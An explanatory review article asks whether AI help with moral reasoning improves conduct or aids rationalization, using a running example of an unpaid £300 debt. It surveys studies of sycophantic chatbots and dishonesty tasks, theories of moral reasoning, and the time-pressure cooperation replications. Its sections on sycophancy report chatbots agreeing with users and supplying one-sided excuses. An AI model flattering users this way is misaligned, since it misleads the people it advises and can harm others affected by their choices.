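# Does AI help with reasoning make people more ethical, or better at rationalizing?

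## What the question means and how researchers measure it

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce reasons for almost any course of action, and many people now talk through personal and moral decisions with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported taking "serious conversations" to an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one. This kind of reasoning assistance, in which an AI helps someone think through a decision by offering advice, arguments, objections or questions, could lead people to act better. It could also make them better at rationalization, which means finding reasons for a choice they favoured on other grounds and presenting those as their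 real reasons. Psychologists and economists have started to test which of these happens, and their answers depend a good deal on what they measure.

Suppose a man borrowed £300 from a friend to repair his car. Eighteen months later the friend has never mentioned the loan, she earns more than he does, and he would like to keep the money. He describes the situation to an AI assistant and asks for help thinking it through.

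The assistant might ask whether they both understood the money as a loan, and what he would think of someone who owed him £300 and stayed quiet. He may then notice that he has been treating her silence as permission, and pay. Or the assistant might offer reasons in his favour: she can afford it, she has probably let it go, he has bought several dinners since, and raising the subject now could embarrass her. All of that may be true, and a fair-minded human friend might mention it too. Thinking about the dinners might lead him to count honestly, deduct £60 and send £240, or it might leave him with a comfortable feeling that they are roughly even. The assistant has also heard only his side of the story.

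Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, point out that decisions about how much to do for others have no objectively correct answer, which makes it easy for an agreeable adviser to justify whatever the user already prefers. Chatbots do tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. But one-sided advice does not determine what the user will do. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, in which the AI disproportionately offered reasons supporting each participant's initial leaning. On average, the advice still moved participants away from that leaning. Someone reluctant to repay a debt, for example, might read the AI's excuses for not paying, find them weak, and repay it.

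### Judgment, intention and conduct

The conversation could change the man's moral judgment (what he believes he ought to do), his stated intention (what he says he will do) or his conduct (whether he pays his friend). These outcomes are easy to confuse, but any of them can change without the others. He might pay while still thinking he was entitled not to, or agree that he should pay but never do it. If he was always going to keep the money, the conversation might only ease his conscience, and a study that recorded only payments would miss this.

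Cheng and colleagues measured judgment and intention. Their participants discussed or imagined a conflict with another person, then rated how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. These questionnaire answers don't show whether participants would actually do any of those things.

Maier and colleagues measured conduct by entering participants in a lottery for £97 and asking how they would divide the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, which made the division an incentivised choice, meaning an experimental decision with real consequences, usually in money. Donations did not differ detectably between participants who had talked to an AI, those who had talked to a person and those who had received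 no advice, even though participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than another person's. Measuring only the ratings would have given a different impression of the AI's influence.

The outcomes can also move together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested attitudes and giving separately, comparing AI with professional fundraisers. AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the fundraisers did, and when participants could donate from a £1 bonus, it raised 14.7 percentage points more of that bonus. But the AI's task was to persuade people to support a given position or charity, which is quite different from helping them think.

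Older research gives reason to be cautious about treating what people say they would do as evidence of what they will do. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that real moral decisions can dramatically contradict the choices people make in hypothetical scenarios. The gap narrowed as the researchers added context to the hypothetical version, so scenarios with little context are probably the worst guide. Intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, examined how people behaved in 47 experiments that had strengthened their intentions. According to a later review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, about 0.36 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily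 differ from one another). On that evidence, a chatbot that makes people less willing to apologise will probably reduce actual apologies too, but by less than the questionnaires suggest.

### More ethical by what standard?

An experiment can show that people gave £5 more after talking to an AI, but the researchers have to supply a standard for judging whether giving more was better. The standard is fairly obvious for the unpaid debt, because he made a promise. It is much less obvious for the lottery prize, since a participant who keeps all £97 to cover the rent has arguably done nothing wrong.

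Studies in this area use several standards for ethical behaviour. Maier and colleagues' donation task measures generosity, while other experiments measure honesty or cooperation within a group. Generosity and cooperation are both forms of prosocial behaviour, which benefits others but involves some personal sacrifice. Cheng and colleagues measure willingness to apologise and make amends, as well as agreement with outside judges. To measure agreement, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

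Each of these measures can mislead. An apology is good mostly when the person has something to apologise for. Reddit's voters hear one side of the story, and Maier and colleagues add that the norm on Reddit is to be argumentative, which makes its users an odd sample of human advisers. People can also cooperate in wrongdoing. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reviews evidence that people break rules more readily when they act together for mutual benefit, partly because helping one another distracts them from the harm to a third party. The paper defines unethical behaviour as acts that harm others and are either illegal or unacceptable to the wider community. By that definition, lying for money at someone's expense is unethical but keeping a lottery prize is not, even though both lower a person's score in an experiment.

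Rationalization has to be measured separately from the choice itself, because it concerns how a person's reasons relate to that choice. Payment data can't distinguish someone who keeps the money for a good reason from someone who keeps it and then finds a reason. It helps to ask for a preference before the conversation, as Maier and colleagues did in the groups that received advice, because this shows whether the conversation changed the decision. Even then, an unchanged decision could mean that the person was right the first time.

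### Games and tasks

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from the public goods game. Four players receive 10 units each, and each decides privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, whoever contributed. A player therefore ends with

(10 − own contribution) + 2 × (sum of all contributions) ÷ 4.

The game doubles each unit a player contributes and splits the result equally among all four players. A player who contributes one unit therefore loses half a unit overall, while the other three gain one and a half units in total.

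| Who puts in all 10 units | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four players | 20 | – |
| Three players | 15 | 25 |
| One player | 5 | 15 |
| Nobody | – | 10 |

This is a social dilemma because each player earns more by defecting (keeping everything), whatever the others do, but the group does better if everyone cooperates. If all four players defect, they end with 10 each instead of the 20 they could have had.

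Researchers usually read a high contribution as cooperative and a low one as selfish, which assumes that players understand the payoffs. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) tested this assumption. They gave each player 40 cents, explained the payoff rule with a worked example, and asked what each player would earn if all four put in 10 cents. The correct answer is 50 cents, made up of the 30 each player kept and 20 returned from the pot. Only 10% of participants answered correctly, and another 33% said 20 cents, leaving out the money the players kept. These two groups together behaved much like the full sample, which is somewhat reassuring, but more than half of the players seem to have decided how much to contribute without being able to say what they would earn.

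In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to another, who has no say. The giver gets nothing back, so researchers treat the amount passed as a measure of generosity. The £97 donation task is essentially this game with a charity as the recipient.

In the die-roll task from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), participants roll a die in private and report the result. They earn the reported number in Swiss francs, except that a six earns nothing. Researchers can't tell whether a particular participant lied, but honest reports would be spread evenly across the six numbers, so a surplus of higher-paying numbers shows how much the group lied overall.

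Researchers estimate honesty from how many people report rolling the worthless six. Among 600 honest people, about 100 would. If only 40 do, then roughly 40% of those who rolled a six told the truth, and researchers assume that the rest of the group is about as honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39% of people were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. Roughly another 20% lied partially, claiming a better number than they had rolled but not the best one. The researchers suggest that this is because people want the money and also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Participants could also roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, which gave them an excuse, since a person might find it easier to report a later roll than to invent a number.

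### The roles an AI system can play

Köbis and colleagues distinguish four roles in which an AI system, like a person, can affect someone's ethical behaviour. A role model influences people who copy what it does, as when human traders imitate a manipulative strategy they have seen trading algorithms use. An adviser recommends a course of action. A partner acts together with the person for a shared gain, and a delegate carries out a task on the person's behalf. Delegation can tempt people to act unethically because they can state a goal and ignore how it is achieved. For example, the man with the debt might tell a budgeting agent to keep his spending down and never ask why the £300 is no longer on the list. Köbis and colleagues worried more about partners and delegates than about role models and advisers, and Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) have since reported that delegating to AI can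 increase dishonest behaviour.

Adviser is the central role for AI that helps with reasoning, because the person still makes the choice and carries it out. In 2021, Köbis and colleagues noted that nobody had yet documented machines giving unethical advice. Advice and support are now among the most common uses of chatbots, according to Cheng and colleagues. An assistant's role can change within one conversation. If it helps the man decide and then drafts a message explaining why he won't be paying, it has also become something of a partner.

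### Terms for reading the evidence

Most of the studies are randomised experiments. Researchers use chance to assign some people to talk to an AI and others not to, so the groups should differ only in that respect.

Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. This stops them from trying twenty comparisons and reporting only the one that worked, or at least lets readers notice if they do. Unplanned analyses can still be useful, as long as researchers label them as unplanned. Maier and colleagues, for instance, preregistered their comparison of donations and say they did not preregister the additional statistics they use to weigh the evidence for "no difference".

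An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to each condition, including those who did not follow the instructions. Suppose researchers tell 100 people to decide within ten seconds and another 100 to wait at least ten seconds. Half of each group are quick deciders who give 8 units, and half are hesitant people who give 4. The time limits don't change what anyone gives, so both groups average 6. If the hesitant half of the hurried group misses the deadline and the researchers drop them, that group's average rises to 8 while the other's stays at 6, and haste appears to make people generous. Keeping everyone in the analysis avoids this error, but it understates a real effect when many participants ignore their instructions. The same issue arises if people assigned to consult a chatbot barely type anything.

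A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an overall estimate. This helps when individual studies are small, but the average depends on which studies people happened to run. A 2019 meta-analysis of dishonesty by Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. *Meaningless Means #3*, a 2023 post by Joe, Leif and Uri on the blog Data Colada, examined some of the results behind these averages. One coin-flip experiment, which rewarded lucky reports with a chocolate, was run in 16 countries under three conditions, so it was counted 48 times. Counting it once would have raised the coin-flip figure to 35%. One of the die-roll results came from 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom appeared to lie. The meta-analysts replied that the gap remained after their corrections, at 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips, but agreed that their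 averages represent only the experiments run so far.

Averaging published results also leaves out studies that nobody published. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles behind that same meta-analysis. About 69% were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result so strong. From the pattern of published results, Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all tests conducted, published or not, would be expected to reach significance, and that exact repetitions of the significant ones would be significant again about 38% of the time. Both estimates are rough, and all of the articles date from before 2019, when preregistration was less common. The estimates are still a good reason to give a large preregistered experiment more weight than many small older ones.

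## Theories of what moral reasoning does

On his own, the man with the £300 debt might think of two or three reasons to keep the money. An assistant can give him ten in seconds, and ten reasons to pay if he asks for those too. How this affects what he does depends partly on what people use moral reasoning for, which philosophers and psychologists have debated for decades. Some think reasoning pushes people to treat others more fairly, sometimes more fairly than they intended. Others think people mostly use it to defend conclusions they have already reached. Nearly all of this work predates chatbots, so using it to make predictions about AI involves some guesswork.

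### Reasoning as a demand for consistency

The philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives an optimistic account of moral reasoning in *The Expanding Circle*. He compares reasoning to an escalator, which people can step onto meaning to go a few metres and then find hard to get off before the end. The first humans to count had no idea that counting would lead to prime numbers, but the later steps followed logically from the earlier ones. Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Our ancestors already had evolved tendencies to help relatives and return favours, and these began to turn into ethics once people could ask one another to explain their actions.

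Singer imagines a member of a tribe who takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. The others will want to know why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" won't satisfy them. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, such as that the best warriors deserve a bigger share. Singer admits that she may say this only because she happens to be a good warrior. But the same reason entitles anyone who fights as well as she does to the same share, and requires her to take less if her skills fade.

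The same demand for consistency can extend beyond the tribe. If "it benefits me" doesn't justify an action, it is hard to see why "it benefits my society" should. Singer concludes that ethical reasoning leads towards giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected, including animals that can feel pain. One of his examples is a French law that let the state confiscate the property of foreigners who died in France. The revolutionary assembly abolished it in 1790, Napoleon's code limited the change to citizens of countries that treated French citizens equally well, and France dropped that limit in 1819. This kind of history is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause, because trade and contact between countries could have widened people's sympathies anyway. Singer accepts that reasoning and wider sympathies probably both contributed.

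A classroom exercise in Singer (1997), *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, shows how the method works on individuals. Singer asks students to imagine passing a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Saving the child would muddy their clothes and make them miss a class, but the students unanimously agree that they should do it. He then asks whether it would matter if the child were in another country and they could save it with a similar sacrifice. Students who say no have to explain why they don't give more to charity. Asking the man what he would think of someone who owed him £300 applies the same method.

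People can remove an inconsistency without behaving any better. The student could decide that distance matters after all, and the man could decide that he wouldn't mind if someone kept his £300. Singer himself notes that people can adopt an implausible belief that makes everything fit, or lose interest in the subject. They can also make self-interest their private principle and use impartial arguments only to impress others, which is hypocritical but consistent. He therefore thinks that reasoning influences individuals less than whole societies, where critics keep raising awkward questions. He quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who wrote in a 1944 study of American racism that the individual is "not left alone to manage his rationalizations as he pleases". Someone who talks privately to an agreeable chatbot is fairly close to being left alone in this way. If Singer is right, easy access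 to reasons should help people who have to defend their choices to those affected much more than people who only have to satisfy themselves.

### Overruling a gut reaction

Reasoning can improve conduct only if it can sometimes override a strong feeling. The psychologist Joshua Greene has looked for evidence of this in sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. In two of these dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, and most people approve of doing so. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path, and most people say this is wrong, although the numbers are the same.

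In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene proposes a dual-process theory to explain why people judge pushing someone to his death differently from flipping a switch that kills him. On this theory, the thought of pushing sets off an automatic emotional response, and people need controlled reasoning to override it and approve of the push. Flipping a switch does not set off that response, so people can decide by comparing the number of lives. In brain scans, Greene and his colleagues found more activity in a region associated with cognitive control when people chose to save the greater number. Studies of brain damage give stronger support, because patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotional responses, approve of sacrificing one person up to five times as often as other people do.

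In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), Greene compares the moral brain to a camera with efficient but inflexible automatic settings and a slower but flexible manual mode. He thinks that good judgment requires both, and that manual mode deserves more trust on unfamiliar problems, which neither evolution nor experience has prepared us for. On this view, an AI that supplies arguments and calculations would be more useful for a problem like dividing a donation between distant charities than for one like an unpaid debt to a friend. People have dealt with such debts for a very long time, so a debtor's unease about keeping the money may be a better guide than any argument for keeping it.

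But choosing to push the man probably doesn't show better moral reasoning. Greene notes that some psychopaths also give this answer more often, presumably because the thought of harming someone bothers them less. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, criticise the theory using a model that separates three reasons for saying "push" that the dilemmas don't distinguish: concern for the five, little concern for the rule against killing, and a general preference for acting over standing by. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, accepts that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one and says that the theory "needs revision", but he maintains that the brain-damage studies point to two distinct processes.

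Greene also thinks that only some moral reasoning is corrective. He argues that deontological philosophy, which judges actions by rights and duties, mostly consists of rationalizing emotional reactions. Deliberate calculation may not serve the greater good, either. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people acting on intuition follow habits that benefit them in daily life, often cooperation, while people who deliberate adjust their behaviour to their self-interest in the particular situation.

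### Reasoning as defence

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes reasoning aimed at accuracy from reasoning aimed at a particular conclusion. Someone who wants a particular conclusion searches memory for facts that support it and uses the rules of inference most likely to support it. This is motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes bias how they search for or weigh evidence. But people also want to feel that they are being reasonable, so they can reach the conclusion only if they can construct a justification that seems fair to them.

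Kunda showed the effect in an experiment in which participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, while men's coffee drinking made no such difference. The comparison with men helps answer the main objection to such research, that people with different beliefs can interpret the same evidence differently without wishful thinking. If heavy coffee drinkers were sceptical only because they knew more about coffee, men who drank a lot of it should have been sceptical too. Many other studies have no such comparison, which makes it much harder to tell whether their results come from a motive or a prior belief.

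Kunda's theory makes the most worrying prediction about AI. If the difficulty of finding a respectable justification limits motivated reasoning, then a tool that supplies such justifications removes much of that limit. The user still has to find the argument reasonable, however, and may discount it if he knows that the assistant would have argued just as fluently for the other side.

Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, gives reasoning a smaller role still. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people construct the reasons afterwards, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. In one of his studies, participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, using two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most participants condemned this at once. When they mentioned birth defects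 or emotional harm, the researchers reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. If their reasons had produced the judgment, losing those reasons should have weakened it.

This is good evidence that people can hold a moral judgment without having a reason for it, but the story was designed to remove every ordinary reason, so it may not be typical. Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that people can interrupt an automatic judgment when motivated to, and that some of today's intuitions come from earlier reasoning that has become habitual. Racial prejudice may be an automatic judgment that people can interrupt. Singer cites research in which babies as young as three months preferred faces of the race most familiar to them, yet many adults have concluded that racial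 discrimination is wrong and support laws against it.

In Haidt's theory, other people can still change someone's mind, mainly by giving them a new intuition. So ten arguments for keeping the money might not change the man's decision, and only make him better at explaining it. That effect would show up in a questionnaire about confidence but not in his payments. A question that made him picture his friend wondering about the £300 could affect his decision more than all ten arguments.

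### Other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber agree that reasoning is often one-sided, but they don't regard this as a malfunction. Their paper *Why do humans reason?* proposes that reasoning evolved for arguing, both to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade us. A speaker who wants to win has little use for the case against his own position. He can also stop at the first passable argument, since the listener will object if it is too weak. The listener has more reason to be careful, because accepting a bad argument could harm him. People should therefore be biased and easily satisfied when they produce arguments, and considerably better at judging other people's.

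Much of the evidence comes from puzzles such as the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten solves this alone, while most groups solve it after discussion. People who don't find the answer themselves can often recognise a good argument for it.

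The source of an argument therefore matters. The man will probably accept the excuse about the dinners if he thinks of it himself, but if an assistant suggests it, he may examine it as he would a stranger's argument and notice that his friend has bought dinners too. That could be why Conlon and Schwardmann found that one-sided reasons from an AI moved people away from their initial leaning, although there are other possible explanations. This advantage may disappear if he keeps prompting until the assistant produces the excuse he had in mind and then rewrites it in his own words, because he is then likely to judge it about as leniently as one he invented.

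Moral disagreements are also harder to settle than the card puzzle, whose answer one member of a group can demonstrate to the others. There may be no way to demonstrate how many dinners equal £300. Listeners also have less reason to check an argument when they already like its conclusion, so an assistant that agrees with the user provides little of the challenge that makes group discussion work. According to the theory, an assistant that argues the friend's side should help more. Users might not think to ask for one, since Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

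### When rationalization is useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks rationalization has a valuable function. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines it as a process in which someone acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. Many actions come from habits, instincts or social norms rather than calculation, and these sources can contain useful information that the person has never put into words.

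Suppose a woman always repays small debts promptly, out of habit. If a friend asks why, she might say that she values trust more than the money. Her answer is false as an account of her motives, because she paid out of habit. But her family may have taught her the habit because prompt repayment keeps friendships intact. If so, she recovers that knowledge by inventing a reason, and can now apply it in other situations, such as returning a borrowed car or keeping a secret.

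By this argument, rationalizing an action is only as useful as the habit or instinct behind it. If greed made someone keep the £300, explaining it afterwards could lead him to believe that he deserves any money his friends forget to ask for. There is also little direct evidence for the benefits. If Cushman is right, people who rationalize more should later make better plans, but this is largely untested. An AI draws the reasons it offers from its training and a short description of the situation. Those reasons may sound better than the woman's own explanation but contain less of what she could learn from her habit.

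Philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis are more concerned about the drawbacks of moral reasoning. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016), they describe how something irrelevant to the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion before settling on it, and then biases how they search for and assess justifications. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) compare this to crime, which needs a motive and an opportunity. In ethics, people have a motive to rationalize because they want to do as they please and still think well of themselves, and they have the opportunity because moral questions are rarely easy to settle. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that intelligence or expertise offers much protection, and suspect that it may make people more prone to rationalize.

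One problem they identify is that rationalization makes criticism less effective. If the dinners aren't the man's real reason for keeping the money, then proving that his friend paid for just as many won't change his mind. He will cite her salary instead. An AI lets him find new justifications with almost no effort, so he has more opportunity to rationalize even if his motive stays the same.

It is hard to say how often people rationalize, because a sincere argument and a rationalization can use identical words, and people usually can't tell by introspection which one they are making. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, a reply to Cushman, Stafford argues that psychologists have overstated the evidence for rationalization.

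### A model of one-sided and even-handed search

A simple calculation illustrates how cheap reasons could either help or harm. The numbers are invented, and the model is not based on data. Suppose that the man wants an excuse for keeping the £300, and that each argument he finds has a 0.2 probability of being one he can accept. If the arguments are independent, the probability that n tries produce at least one acceptable excuse is

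1 − 0.8ⁿ.

With three tries, about as many as he might manage alone, he finds an excuse 49% of the time, compared with 89% with ten tries.

Now suppose that he also looks for an equal number of objections, and that each has an independent 0.2 probability of defeating whatever excuse he has found. He keeps an excuse only if he finds one and every objection fails, which has the probability

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.8ⁿ.

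| Arguments found (and objections, if he looks for them) | He has an excuse after a one-sided search | He has an excuse after an even-handed search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | 49% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

Considering ten arguments instead of three makes an excuse much more likely when the search is one-sided and much less likely when it is even-handed. An equally capable assistant can produce either result, depending on whether it raises objections, on request or unprompted.

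The even-handed result depends heavily on the assumption that one good objection defeats the whole case for keeping the money, as "you promised to pay it back" might. But some objections rebut only one argument, such as the claim about the dinners. If each of the ten arguments faces one objection of this narrower kind, at least one excuse survives 83% of the time, barely less than with no objections at all. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe this problem, in which a person who loses one argument moves to another. An assistant that rebuts each excuse could therefore achieve much less than one that asks about the promise.

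The man may also judge objections more harshly than excuses. If each objection has only a 0.05 probability of persuading him, he still has an excuse 53% of the time after ten arguments and ten broad objections. The calculation also generously assumes that the arguments are independent, but an assistant's ten arguments may be three arguments in different words. And he may become less likely to accept an argument as arguments become easier to get.

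The model also assumes that he would be better off without any excuse, but some excuses are true. His friend might really have told him to forget about the money, and it would be a mistake if an even-handed search led him to stop believing her. The model also leaves out his decision, which need not follow from whether he has an excuse.

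## Does time to think make people less cooperative?

The man with the £300 debt could pay his friend on impulse or think it over first, and theories of moral reasoning disagree about which would make him more likely to pay. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this question by giving people a social dilemma and controlling how long they have to decide. Early experiments suggested that people cooperate less when they have longer to think. If that were true, it would be a reason to worry about any tool that encourages thinking, even one that gives balanced advice. But most later experiments found little or no effect, and much of the argument since then has been about how to treat participants who missed a deadline.

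### The social heuristics hypothesis

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues developed the social heuristics hypothesis to explain why people often cooperate with strangers when it costs them money. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) sets out the reasoning. In daily life, people mostly deal with others they will meet again, who can warn their friends about a cheat or refuse to help next time. Cooperating is usually in people's interest, so it becomes a habit that they apply without much thought in unfamiliar situations. An anonymous game played once in a laboratory is different, because nobody will find out who kept their money or be able to retaliate. Players who act on habit will cooperate anyway, but players who stop to think may notice that they can safely keep the money.

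This leads to three predictions. Extra thinking should reduce cooperation only where cooperation doesn't pay. It should make less difference to people who distrust those around them, since they are less likely to have the cooperative habit, and to people who have played many of these games and learned that the habit costs them money.

The hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that thinking would lead the man to keep the £300. He will see his friend again, and if he thinks carefully about his own interests, he may conclude that keeping her money would risk a valuable friendship. The concern is greater if he owes the money to a stranger who has lost his address.

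### The original experiments

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies of economic games in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) and found that people who decided faster cooperated more. This is weak evidence about intuition, because people who feel torn take longer to decide whether or not they are relying on intuition. Someone with a firm policy of sharing, reached after years of reflection, would also answer quickly. Goeschl and Lohse cite several papers warning that correlations with response time can mislead researchers in this way.

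The team therefore also controlled how long participants took to decide. In two of the studies, one online and one with students in a laboratory, participants played the four-player public goods game and had to either decide within ten seconds or wait at least ten seconds. In the laboratory study, those who met the ten-second limit contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their $4 than those who waited as instructed, a difference of about 61 cents. In a separate experiment, people encouraged to trust their intuitions also contributed more than people encouraged to reflect.

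But about half of the participants under time pressure missed the deadline, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. With everyone included, neither time-limit study showed a statistically significant difference on its own, although the two combined did. In the laboratory study, this difference was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.84 to 19.00.

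Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues then ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries (*Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, 2013). None confirmed that time pressure increased cooperation. Tinghög and colleagues concluded that the original result came from excluding people who responded too late.

### How missing people can create an effect

Suppose 100 people play under time pressure and another 100 under a forced delay, and the time limits have no effect on how much anyone contributes. Each group contains 34 quick deciders, who contribute 72% of their money, and 66 slow deciders, who contribute 58%. Under time pressure, all 66 slow deciders miss the deadline. Under the forced delay, 8 of the quick deciders answer too soon.

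| Who is in the comparison | Average under time pressure | Average under forced delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 72.0% (34 people) | 62.0% (92 people) | 10 points |

Dropping the people who broke the rules makes time pressure appear to raise contributions by 10 points, although it changed nobody's behaviour.

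The contributions in this example are invented, but the shares of people who keep to each limit are close to those in the largest replication. The example also depends on slow deciders being less generous, as Rand, Greene and Nowak found in their own data.

The example is also consistent with the original effect being real but diluted by the people who missed the deadline. Both sides therefore had a reasonable argument, and more experiments with the same design were unlikely to settle the disagreement unless most participants met the deadline.

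### The first meta-analysis

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, covered 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The studies encouraged intuition or deliberation in several ways, including time limits. Rand separated pure cooperation, which is against a player's own interest, from strategic cooperation, which can be in the player's interest, for example because the other player can respond. Participants showed 17.3% more pure cooperation when researchers promoted intuition, but strategic cooperation did not differ significantly. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is harder to explain as a general tendency for hurried people to give more.

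In *Social dilemma cooperation*, Rand analysed 31 studies with 13,447 participants and found, as he had predicted, that intuition increased cooperation by a similar amount in men and women.

The results for time limits were weaker. Time-pressure studies in the 2016 meta-analysis showed an average increase in cooperation of 4.3 percentage points when researchers excluded people who missed the limits, but only 1.3 points when they included everyone. Results also differed between research groups. Groups unconnected with Rand's team ran 12 of the 27 studies that controlled decision time, and none of those 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation.

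### The replication in 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen, whose earlier study had found no effect of time pressure, proposed a much larger test. In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), they and their colleagues repeated the laboratory study with 3,596 participants in 21 laboratories across 12 countries. Each laboratory preregistered its plan, and the report included every completed study regardless of its result. Rand supplied the original materials, vetted the procedure and suggested adding a visible timer, which his later studies had used.

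The timer didn't solve the problem. Only 34.1% of participants under time pressure met the ten-second deadline, compared with 92.5% who waited long enough under the forced delay. The main results were:

| Who is in the comparison | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

A positive number means people under time pressure contributed more. With everyone included, the replication's confidence interval ran from −2.60 to 1.86 points. Results in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87, about as much variation as chance would produce if the effect were the same everywhere.

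In the Copenhagen laboratory, the apparent effect of time pressure depended on which participants were included in the analysis. The 107 participants under time pressure contributed 53.5% of their money on average, compared with 61% among the 109 who were told to wait, so time pressure seemed to make people less cooperative. But among those who followed the timing instructions, the 42 who met the deadline contributed 73.3% and the 100 who waited contributed 60%, so time pressure seemed to make people much more cooperative. The result reversed because the 65 people who missed the deadline, and were left out of the second comparison, contributed only about 41%.

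In *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) replied that an intention-to-treat analysis necessarily underestimates a real effect when so few people follow the instructions. He also accepted that the lack of an effect "does raise important questions about the existence of a causal effect", according to Medical Xpress (2017). He considered the results ambiguous, because either a true effect or selection bias could explain them, and offered further analyses to support a true effect.

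By a rough calculation, low compliance could have hidden a modest effect, but it can't easily explain the whole 10-point gap. If time pressure had raised contributions by 10 points among the 34% who met the deadline and had no effect on anyone else, the difference between the full groups should have been about 3.4 points, well above the top of the replication's confidence interval. An effect of about 5 points among those who met the deadline would still fit within that interval. Bouwmeester and colleagues similarly argue that the gap could be real only if time pressure made the late participants less cooperative, by making them deliberate even more than people told to wait.

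Many participants who missed the deadline were still under some time pressure and decided fairly quickly. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, average decision times ranged from 11.5 to 15.3 seconds under time pressure and from 22 to 33.7 seconds under the forced delay. In the other laboratory, in India, both groups averaged more than 40 seconds, and only 8 of the 88 people under time pressure answered in time.

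### Experience, trust and understanding

Supporters of the hypothesis also explain null results by arguing that many participants have played these games before and no longer have the intuitions researchers are looking for. Cone and Rand tested this with 751 online workers, many of whom were probably familiar with the usual instructions. Half read the standard description of a group contributing to a common project, and the other half read about a competition against three opponents, but the payoffs were the same.

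Time pressure increased contributions in the competition, where the wording was new, but not in the standard version. Cone and Rand included everyone in this analysis, so the dispute about late responders doesn't affect it. This is one of the better results for the hypothesis, particularly because a simple urge to follow social norms should have made hurried people more selfish in a competition. But if experience explains why the standard version showed no effect, newcomers should show one with the standard wording. In the 21-laboratory replication, 2,000 participants said they had never taken part in anything similar, and those under time pressure contributed 2.19 points less than those who had to wait.

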